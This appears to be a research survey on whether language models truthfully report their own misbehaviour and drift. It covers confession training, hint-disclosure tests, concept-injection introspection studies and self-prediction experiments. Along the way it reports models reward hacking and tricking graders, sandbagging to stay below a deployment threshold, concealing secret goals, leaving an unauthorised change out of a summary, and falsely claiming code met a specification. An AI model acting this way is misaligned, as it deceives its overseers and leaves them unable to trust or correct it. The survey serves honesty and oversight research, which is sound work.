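### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for making admissions more reliable. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after its answer when a system message requests one. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

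The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If one reward covered both the answer and the confession, a model that had tricked the grader could lower its reward by admitting it. OpenAI therefore rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and the confession only for honesty. Because the confession doesn't affect the answer's reward, a model that cheats can keep whatever reward it gained by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

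The judge that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier than deceiving the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, a lie might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But an honest confession can point to the exact line of code that cheats, which is easy to check. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. The argument is weaker for drift the model hasn't noticed, because the model then has no such evidence to offer.

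One experiment supports this reasoning. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put labels such as "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge missed more and more violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all the violations.

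OpenAI also tested confessions on datasets designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, made-up facts and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not of violations:

unconfessed violations, as a share of responses = violation rate × (1 − hit rate)

The hit rate here is the share of violations that the model confesses. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, unconfessed violations in 4.4% of all responses would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its violations. If it broke them in half of its responses, it would have failed to confess only about 9%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, gives a rougher but more direct measure. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

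Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. This improvement is useful, but the model may have learned to check its work more thoroughly rather than become more willing to tell the truth.

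Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the missed confessions were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay under 50%. A model that drifts could also accurately report what it did but leave out why.

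According to OpenAI, almost all the remaining misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is a serious limitation for detecting drift, because training a model to report what it knows can't reveal a departure it doesn't recognise. When GPT-4o-mini drifted from its profit goal, for example, it wrote as though the fund had already decided to become more sustainable. A model in that position might list sustainability as one of its objectives and sincerely confess that it had met them all.

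Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit to hidden goals. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. They then gave it tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with a secret goal in the system prompt and orders not to reveal it. Without the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. With it, the model's answers to a direct question had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means it admitted every hidden goal and never confessed to one it didn't have.

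This is strong evidence that training can reduce deliberate concealment. But the model's instructions stated the secret goal, so the model only had to report what it had been told, without having to notice that it had drifted. The researchers also scored whether the model had a secret goal, not whether it had pursued it. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li note that the training causes the model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those it was trained on. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids changing the model's normal behaviour by training an honest persona in a separate add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work.

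Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted misbehaviour confessed to a specific and alarming goal. Such confessions tended to be about maximising engagement or collecting data, and their details depended largely on the question. Confessions of drift therefore need to be checked against runs without drift, like any other report.

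### Do models say what influenced them?

Researchers have also tested whether models truthfully report the reasons for their answers. A common method is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model then switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether it says so. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to test reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

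Newer results suggest that models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found this pattern in 55.4% of cases. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. Both GPT-OSS-120B figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. In the same study, two ways of classifying the models' reasoning gave overall acknowledgement rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

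A model that answers a chemistry question without mentioning a hint hasn't denied using it, because the user didn't ask what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about their omissions. They gave three models tasks such as listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Normally, over 99% of the lists included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason to exclude him into the model's chain of thought. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The models usually left out the expected item, and the researchers asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

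| Model | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The models often made up other reasons, such as wanting a more diverse list. Qwen3-235B usually reported a planted reason when the reason was respectable, so it was evidently able to report one. It reported the extreme reason, "I hate humans", much less often, which suggests that it sometimes withheld a reason it could have given. However, the model hadn't come up with that reason itself, and may have rejected it as an explanation because it didn't fit how the model normally describes itself.

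The disclosure rates may also be somewhat too low, because the total may include runs in which the model had no omission to explain. Hao and colleagues report follow-up answers for all 30,000 runs with planted reasons, but DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 26% of the extreme cases and 44% of the plausible ones.

The researchers also examined Qwen3-8B's activations while it gave its explanations, and found patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. This is weak evidence of deliberate concealment, because a model trying to please the user might show the flattery pattern in a truthful explanation too. To be good evidence, the patterns would have to be stronger in false explanations than in comparable true ones.

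### Why a report can be missing

A model may fail to report a departure from its assigned goal because it did not detect it, because it did not regard its action as a departure, or because it detected the departure and withheld the information. Rewarding honesty could help with withholding, but a model that did not detect the departure needs a better way to monitor its work, and one that misread its instructions needs clearer ones.

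| Reason for the missing report | Likely reasoning during the task | Likely answer to a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Did not register the departure | Does not mention it | Denies it, or discovers it by rereading |
| Did not regard it as a departure | Describes the action as allowed | Describes the action and defends it |
| Withheld it | Recognises that the action is wrong | Admits it or lies |

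A model's reasoning is the best place to start looking for an admission, although the lack of one there proves little. On one task that allowed only a few programming operations, models often used forbidden ones, and METR could not tell whether they were breaking the rule to score higher or had forgotten it.

Many agents seem to notice what they are doing but see it as legitimate. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 reward-hacking runs on machine-learning tasks. In 42.7% of them, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Some agents in Ozer and Nti's experiment decided that the tests overrode the specification, and one DeepSeek agent called the tests "the source of truth". When the researchers added an instruction that the specification took priority, no agent cheated in 280 new episodes, and agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. This suggests that unclear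 priorities caused much of the original cheating. But in the same instruction, the researchers also told agents to explain the conflict and said that doing so was acceptable, which gave agents that would have cheated knowingly less reason to cheat.

The evidence of withholding is strongest when an agent's reasoning shows that it recognised a problem its report conceals. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol considered adding a special case and wrote in its reasoning, "I wonder if the grader would catch it." Its report then described the special case as an expected "compatibility value". In a simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model left an unauthorised change out of its summary and admitted it only when someone asked directly.

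A model can recognise a conflict without thinking it has done something wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised the conflict and failed to disclose it in 98 episodes, but both judges found that it had called its approach a hack or cheating in only 20 of all its episodes. At least 78 of the 98 therefore lack that clearer sign, perhaps partly because only summaries of its reasoning were available. In 64 episodes, however, it falsely reported that the code followed the specification, which is hard to explain as an honest difference of interpretation.

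Lie detectors have the same problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that researchers can test a lie detector only on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They found that many existing test models don't meet this requirement. A model trained to make a false statement may have come to believe it, or may repeat it automatically. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some concealment because, as Anthropic points out, a model can hide a great deal without saying anything false. For example, an agent that rewrites its code to satisfy a faulty test can truthfully report that all the tests passed.

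Researchers could learn more by changing one factor at a time. They could show the same model the instructions and the action in a new conversation, without saying who took the action, and ask whether it was allowed. If the model defends the action there too, it probably didn't regard it as a departure. If it condemns the action, it could have recognised the problem during the task, but this doesn't show that it did. The researchers could then ask about the departure in the same words each time, changing only the penalty for admitting it. If the model admits more when there is no penalty, it was probably withholding something when there was one.

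## Can models detect changes made to their internal activations?

Some language models can sometimes report that an experimenter has altered their activations, even though nothing in the text reveals it. The share of trials in which they do so ranges from almost zero to about 95%, depending on the model, the wording of the question and whether researchers have trained the model for the task. Researchers disagree about how much self-monitoring these reports require.

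When models spotted edits to their written reasoning, they used clues that any careful reader could have found. Concept injection leaves no such clues, so a model has to use information outside the transcript to report it correctly.

### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey first made a pattern for each of 50 randomly chosen words, such as "bread" and "volcanoes". To make the volcano pattern, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about volcanoes" and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. These activations also reflect things unrelated to volcanoes, such as the fact that a user has asked for information. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words removes most of that:

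concept pattern = activations for "volcanoes" − average activations for other words

The experimenter then gives the model a new prompt and adds the pattern to its activations at one layer:

altered activations = original activations + strength × concept pattern

Models can detect an injection only if its strength is in a moderate range. They usually don't report a weak injection, and the injected concept dominates the reply when the injection is very strong. After a strong "dust" injection, for example, the model wrote about a speck of dust as if one were in front of it. For Claude Opus 4.1, strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

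In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that it is possible to inject "thoughts" into its network, and that this will happen on half the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has just written an irrelevant word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one reply, the model denied any injection, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters" and then wrote "wait, that's odd". This isn't evidence that the model can access its internal activations, though noticing odd text in this way would still be useful for catching drift.

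### What Lindsey found

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported and correctly named the injected thought in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A false alarm rate of 3% could still produce that result by chance, but 20% is well above 3%. The model probably detected a change in more than 20% of trials, since replies that reported a thought but named the wrong one counted as failures.

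Opus 4.1 missed most injections, sometimes even when they affected what it wrote. In one case, while the ocean pattern was active, it denied detecting anything and added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An injection might simply make a model misread its input, as if the word "bread" had appeared on the page. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. The model could often name the injected concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and it could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to. All the Claude models did both well above chance at their best settings.

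The reports depended heavily on warning the model about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies contained any hint of the injected concept. These results give little reason to expect a model to report drift to a user who doesn't ask about it at the right moment.

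### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to drift because it concerns a model's own intentions. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

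Lindsey then repeated the test but added the "bread" pattern to the activations while the model read the sentence, before the planted word appeared. This time, Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as its own answer and made up a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for the planted word reduced denials more than adding a pattern for another word did. Adding the "bread" pattern after the planted word, while the model read the question about that word, did not have a similar effect.

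The visible text was the same with and without the injection. If the model had only reread the conversation and judged whether "bread" was a likely answer, it should have disowned the word both times. It must have relied partly on activations from before the word, which carry information about its upcoming output.

A drifting model would need roughly this check to tell whether it meant to change direction. The check could catch a word that the model's earlier activations didn't favour, whether an experimenter planted it or random sampling produced it. It would probably miss gradual drift, because those activations would tend to favour each step. When GPT-4o-mini wrote about its fund's "need to pivot", for example, its activations just beforehand presumably favoured those words, so the sentence would pass the check as intended. To notice the drift, the model would have to compare its current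 intention with the original instruction, and Lindsey's experiment doesn't test whether models can do that.

The experiment also shows that a model's account of its intentions can be unreliable. Altering the activations Opus 4.1 relied on led it to claim that it had chosen a word it had not chosen, and to explain why.

The planted-word test worked best with injections slightly past the middle of the network, and injecting at the layer that suited the injected-thought test had no effect on the planted-word test. The two abilities therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on the other, or on a test of drift.

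### Why models report so few of the changes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism behind this ability in models with downloadable weights, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that the ability comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B gained the ability when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, while training on good replies alone did not produce it.

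Post-training also seems to suppress the reports, perhaps by teaching assistants to deny that they have thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations a direction associated with refusing requests. At one injection strength, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If Gemma had only become more likely to say "yes" to everything, both rates would have risen by similar amounts. But the intervention may have made Gemma more willing to report weak evidence without improving the evidence. We can't tell from these figures, because Gemma gave no false alarms before the intervention, so we can't measure how cautious it was.

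The researchers also traced how an injection leads the model to answer "yes". By default, a set of "gate" features pushes the model towards answering "no". Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions, and together they can suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their undisturbed levels during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates respond to many different concepts, and the model names the injected concept largely through other parts of the network.

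A model may therefore carry information about a change without revealing it in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a stricter version of the test. They injected a concept only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model had no ongoing injection or odd wording of its own to react to, so any sign of the injection had to come from stored results of the earlier processing.

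With no background information, the injection raised the model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a network could use information about its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. They also converted the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near the end of the network, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

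The document lowered accuracy for at least one model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen detected the injections even when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told it that they had retrained its weights, so it apparently could not identify how they had changed it.

The study's vaguest question, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", worked well with every document tested and with no document at all, giving accuracies of 68% to 84%. It is the question most like a mind-wandering probe, but also the easiest to answer without self-monitoring, because the model could name an active concept without detecting that it was out of place.

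### Training models to detect injections

Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) studied DeepSeek-7B, a small model that detected and named an injected concept in only one of 240 trials before training. Fonseca Rivera injected 40 concepts at the last token before the reply and trained the model to answer "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. The model also learned to say that it detected nothing in an equal number of examples without an injection.

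On 20 new concepts, the trained model reported an injection 95% of the time. It named the concept in 85% of trials at the weakest strength and 55% at the strongest, where it tended to get stuck repeating "I detect". It gave no false alarms in 60 trials. The 85% is 17 correct answers out of only 20, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 95%.

The model had learned more than a list of 40 patterns, but only the concepts were new in the test. The layer, the position of the injection and the range of strengths were the same as in training, and Fonseca Rivera did not try the planted-word test or Lindsey's other experiments. The results give no evidence that the model would notice its own reasoning drifting away from a question.

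Macar and colleagues tried a smaller intervention. They left Gemma's weights unchanged and trained a single constant pattern to add to its activations. On 100 new concepts, this raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They interpret this improvement as bringing out an ability the model already had. They also report that Fonseca Rivera and David Africa later trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections, but that the training made the models less likely to refuse requests.

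The main results so far are as follows.

| Model and condition | Reported a change | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
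| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B (Fonseca Rivera) | 1.2% | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B, trained, weakest strength | 95% | 85% | 0% |

The Qwen figures are average probabilities of the answer "yes", while the others are shares of replies. The strengths and layers also differ, so the table is a better guide to the effect of each change than to which model is best.

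### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model say "yes" more often to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online analysis of 14 downloadable models, argues that this check can miss a real bias.

The argument rests on how a model chooses between two answers. It gives each a score, and if d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", then:

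probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 3 to d, the log-odds of answering "yes", on every question. When asked whether the Earth is flat, the model might have a d of −10, so the injection would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.09%, a change too small to notice in its replies. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, the model might be less sure of "no", with a d of −2, and the injection would raise the probability of "yes" from 12% to 73%. The model would then appear to detect the injection, even though the injection had only made it more likely to answer "yes" to every question.

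The author therefore compared the shift in d on the detection question with the shift on factual questions. Averaged over the 14 models, the difference was 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). In several models, injection also pushed answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no". The author concludes that injection mostly weakens whatever preference a model started with.

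This is a serious objection to tests that count only "yes" answers, but the average combines models with opposite results. The detection question shifted much more than the factual ones in Qwen-1.7B (by 4.14) and much less in Qwen-32B (by 2.83). The analysis also covered seven depths and five strengths per model. If its averages pool them all, they could dilute an effect that is strong at only one or two layers.

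In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a narrower bias in Qwen3-235B. At many layers, injection made the model about as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of its coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

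These answers weaken the case that Qwen can introspect. But at the layers where Qwen did not also claim that another model had been injected, it reported its own injections more often than it answered "yes" to any of the absurd questions. Injection in the middle layers also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to the detection question but less likely to answer "yes" to plain factual questions, which a general bias toward "yes" can't explain.

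Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their activation patterns, first in one direction and then in the other. If detection only required a push toward "yes", at most one direction should trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of pairs. Bias probably accounts for some of the reported detections, and perhaps most of them at some layers, but not all.

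### Asking where the change was

Hahami and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by asking where a change occurred instead of whether one had. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a version of this test in which the model reads nine numbered sentences, the experimenter disturbs its activations during one of them, and the model has to say which one. A disturbance that only makes the model more likely to say "yes" does not help it choose the right sentence, and guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. Favouring certain numbers would not be expected to improve on that rate, because the researchers disturbed each of the nine positions equally often.

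They gave this test to OLMo 3 32B at several stages of its initial training. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. The disturbance was four times the size of a typical activation.

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

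Early in training, the classifier could easily find the location in the activations, but the model could not report it. The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples, which the model did not get. By the end of this training, the model had nearly caught up with the classifier, without any training as an assistant.

Rubin and colleagues urge caution about even the 89.6% result. Their classifier scored 37.2% on the untrained network, so the architecture alone carries some trace of a large disturbance forward to the answer. A model may need to do little more than detect this trace. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at the network's seventh layer instead of its first, although the classifier still scored 83.1%.

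The early gap shows why finding drift in a model's activations wouldn't prove that the model can report it. The later success isn't very encouraging for detecting drift either, because there is no reason to expect a slow change of topic to produce a change four times the size of a normal activation at one identifiable sentence.

### Sensing a change without knowing what it is

Models often correctly report that a concept was injected but name the wrong one. Using 821 concepts, Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 such mistakes from Qwen3-235B, and the model guessed "apple" in 74.8% of them. Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more often than any other wrong answer. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "sea" for "oceans".

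Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model names the right concept, it may be because the injection is still running and makes that word more likely. Two of their experiments support this. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. When Qwen guessed right, the word tended to come later in the reply than a wrong guess did, as would happen if the injection took time to make the right word more likely than "apple".

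Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find information about which concept was injected. After the injection had ended, they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffling the list so that a tendency to say a particular word would not help. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information. Readings from a late layer provided 1.66 bits in the best of 24 prompting conditions. These readings identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases but never "cats" or "bread".

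Lederman and Mahowald reply that a lasting trace of a concept isn't the same as recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* also favours the sceptical view. Its author asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". The matching concept did not produce a significantly larger shift towards "yes" in any of the 14 models.

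A drift report could be useful even if the model reported only that something was off, because it could then reread its reasoning and find the problem. But the model's account of what had distracted it might be a wrong guess, so researchers should score whether a model reports drift separately from whether it describes the drift correctly.

### When the prompt alone makes the state unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual in every trial with an injection. Singh and colleagues separated the injection from the unusual state by adding a condition they call "gaslight". They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This should push the model's activations towards the concept without anyone editing them directly.

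When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only that there was or wasn't an injection, they often reported injections on trials with manipulated text. After Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen tended to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two possible answers but failed with three. A general sensitivity to unusual states therefore explains these models' reports at least as well as awareness of interventions does.

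This objection matters less for drift, because a user wants to know that an agent has left its task whether the cause is a misleading message or something deep in the network. But a model that reports anything unusual would not be reporting drift specifically. It would raise false alarms whenever a user made a strange but legitimate request, and it would fail to report a familiar, well-written answer to the wrong question.

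### A case for self-monitoring

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply to the sceptics in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters a list of ten tokens and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so the model could not infer the position from text it had already written. The models gave the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, depending on the model. They also wrongly named a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection.

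The researchers also studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each model, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. To separate the two roles, the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their undisturbed state made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried a position.

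Zou and colleagues argue that the models therefore process information about their own state and separately control whether they report it. They see this as support for a functional form of metacognition. They don't accept anomaly detection as a rival explanation, because detecting an internal anomaly could be the first stage of introspection.

They also doubt that the models respond to just any disturbance. When they injected random patterns of the same size, the models named a position no more often than with no injection. However, the researchers had chosen the injection layers, strengths and concepts that gave the best results, and made no such selection for the random patterns. Rubin and colleagues found a much smaller difference in one test of OLMo, which located random patterns 32.6% of the time and concepts 42.8%. Whether models notice random disturbances evidently depends on the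 set-up.

The two groups of heads are good evidence of a real and fairly specific mechanism, but weaker evidence that a model represents its own state as a state, which Singh and colleagues require. A burglar alarm can also have one circuit that triggers the siren and another that shows which window is open, without representing its own state in this sense.

### What injected concepts can tell us about drift

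The successful reports show that what a model says about itself can depend on its activations and not only on its transcript, which tests of edited reasoning could not show. A model would need this general kind of ability to notice its reasoning drifting from the task before the drift appeared in the text.

The same mechanism probably would not respond to gradual drift. An injected thought about volcanoes appears suddenly and does not fit the surrounding text, but gradual drift may fit the text that led to it. By the time GPT-4o-mini was buying wind-turbine shares, its context already contained a long record of criticism about pollution, so a thought about sustainability would have fit. A detector that compares a model's state with its recent context might be least sensitive when the drift has gone furthest.

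The wording of the question also matters, because a drifting model can truthfully say that it detects no injected thought. When Macar and colleagues didn't mention injection and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms. A question about drift would at least give the model something definite to check, namely whether its reasoning still serves the instruction. It might also avoid some of the reluctance that post-training seems to create, since reporting drift doesn't require a model to claim that it has thoughts.

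These experiments provide little evidence about the newest models. Lindsey ran the tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other experiments used downloadable models. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested and did best overall, but among the others, more capable models were not consistently better at detecting injected thoughts. General progress since then may or may not have improved detection.

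Researchers could make the method more closely resemble drift by weakly steering the model's activations toward a competing goal partway through a long task, slowly increasing the steering strength, and asking the model whether it was still doing what the user had asked. Its answers would be evidence of access to its internal activations only until the steering began to affect its output, because the model could then notice the change by rereading what it had written.

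## Do models know more about themselves than an outside reader does?

If the hedge-fund agent rereads its log and correctly writes "I have drifted from my goal", it may be reporting only what a second model could find in the same log. Researchers have often compared models' descriptions of themselves with those of outside observers, though not on drift. Models have often had little or no advantage in describing themselves, but several tests have found one.

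### Useful reports and introspective reports

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) explain privileged access in *In-Context Neurofeedback* with the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, whereas others have to infer it from their expression, words or a physiological measurement. For a model, strict privileged access to a fact requires that the model can reliably recover the fact because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't.

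*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The paper illustrates what this excludes with a hypothetical experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

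An agent that discovers its drift by rereading its log is in the same position. Its report can still be useful, because the agent already has the log in its context and nobody else may be reading it. But a user who doubts the report can give the log to another model without losing any information. Privileged access would matter most when the log shows no sign of drift, for instance because only the activations have changed so far.

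The usual way to test for it is to compare two accuracies:

self-advantage = accuracy of the model's reports about itself − accuracy of an outsider's reports about that model

If a model and an outside reader each classify 80% of runs correctly, the model's self-advantage is zero, even though its reports are fairly good. This comparison is fair only if both see the same evidence. If the model can read a hidden chain of thought that the outside reader can't, it may score higher only because it has more to read.

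### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) report the best-known positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about answers the models had not yet given. For example, a model might see the words "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of the continuation it would write. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without a chain of thought, and the researchers then ran the original prompt separately to see what it wrote.

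Researchers trained each model on up to 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same kind and number of examples about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model did better on itself, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving at about 35%, so more training data didn't close the gap.

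The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had evidently learned more than a fixed description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then identifying the property in question. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, since a model can't work through a whole story internally before producing its first word. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. Drift usually develops over many steps, so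 self-simulation gives little reason to expect a model to foresee it.

The test most relevant to drift found that models had no advantage over an outside reader. Models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama. This test is relevant because the trading agents that drifted had faced a long series of similar pushes.

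### Every model is most similar to itself

A model could also predict itself well without introspection, because models with similar designs and training data tend to behave alike, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with nearly identical ones, some of which differed only in their random starting weights.

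They tested 21 downloadable models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences show which it is more disposed to write:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the models questions such as which sentence was better English, and calculated a stated preference from the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that can introspect should state preferences that match its own direct preferences better than they match a twin's.

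The models generally answered questions about grammar accurately, so they understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of very similar models. The researchers found the same pattern when models chose the next word of a text, including random strings of words with no right answer.

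This is a better control for similarity than Binder and colleagues used, but it tests an odd kind of self-knowledge. A model asked whether a sentence is good English may reasonably answer from its knowledge of English, without using its own probabilities. The models also were not trained to predict their own behavior. The results therefore count more against introspection in ordinary models than against the findings in models trained to predict themselves.

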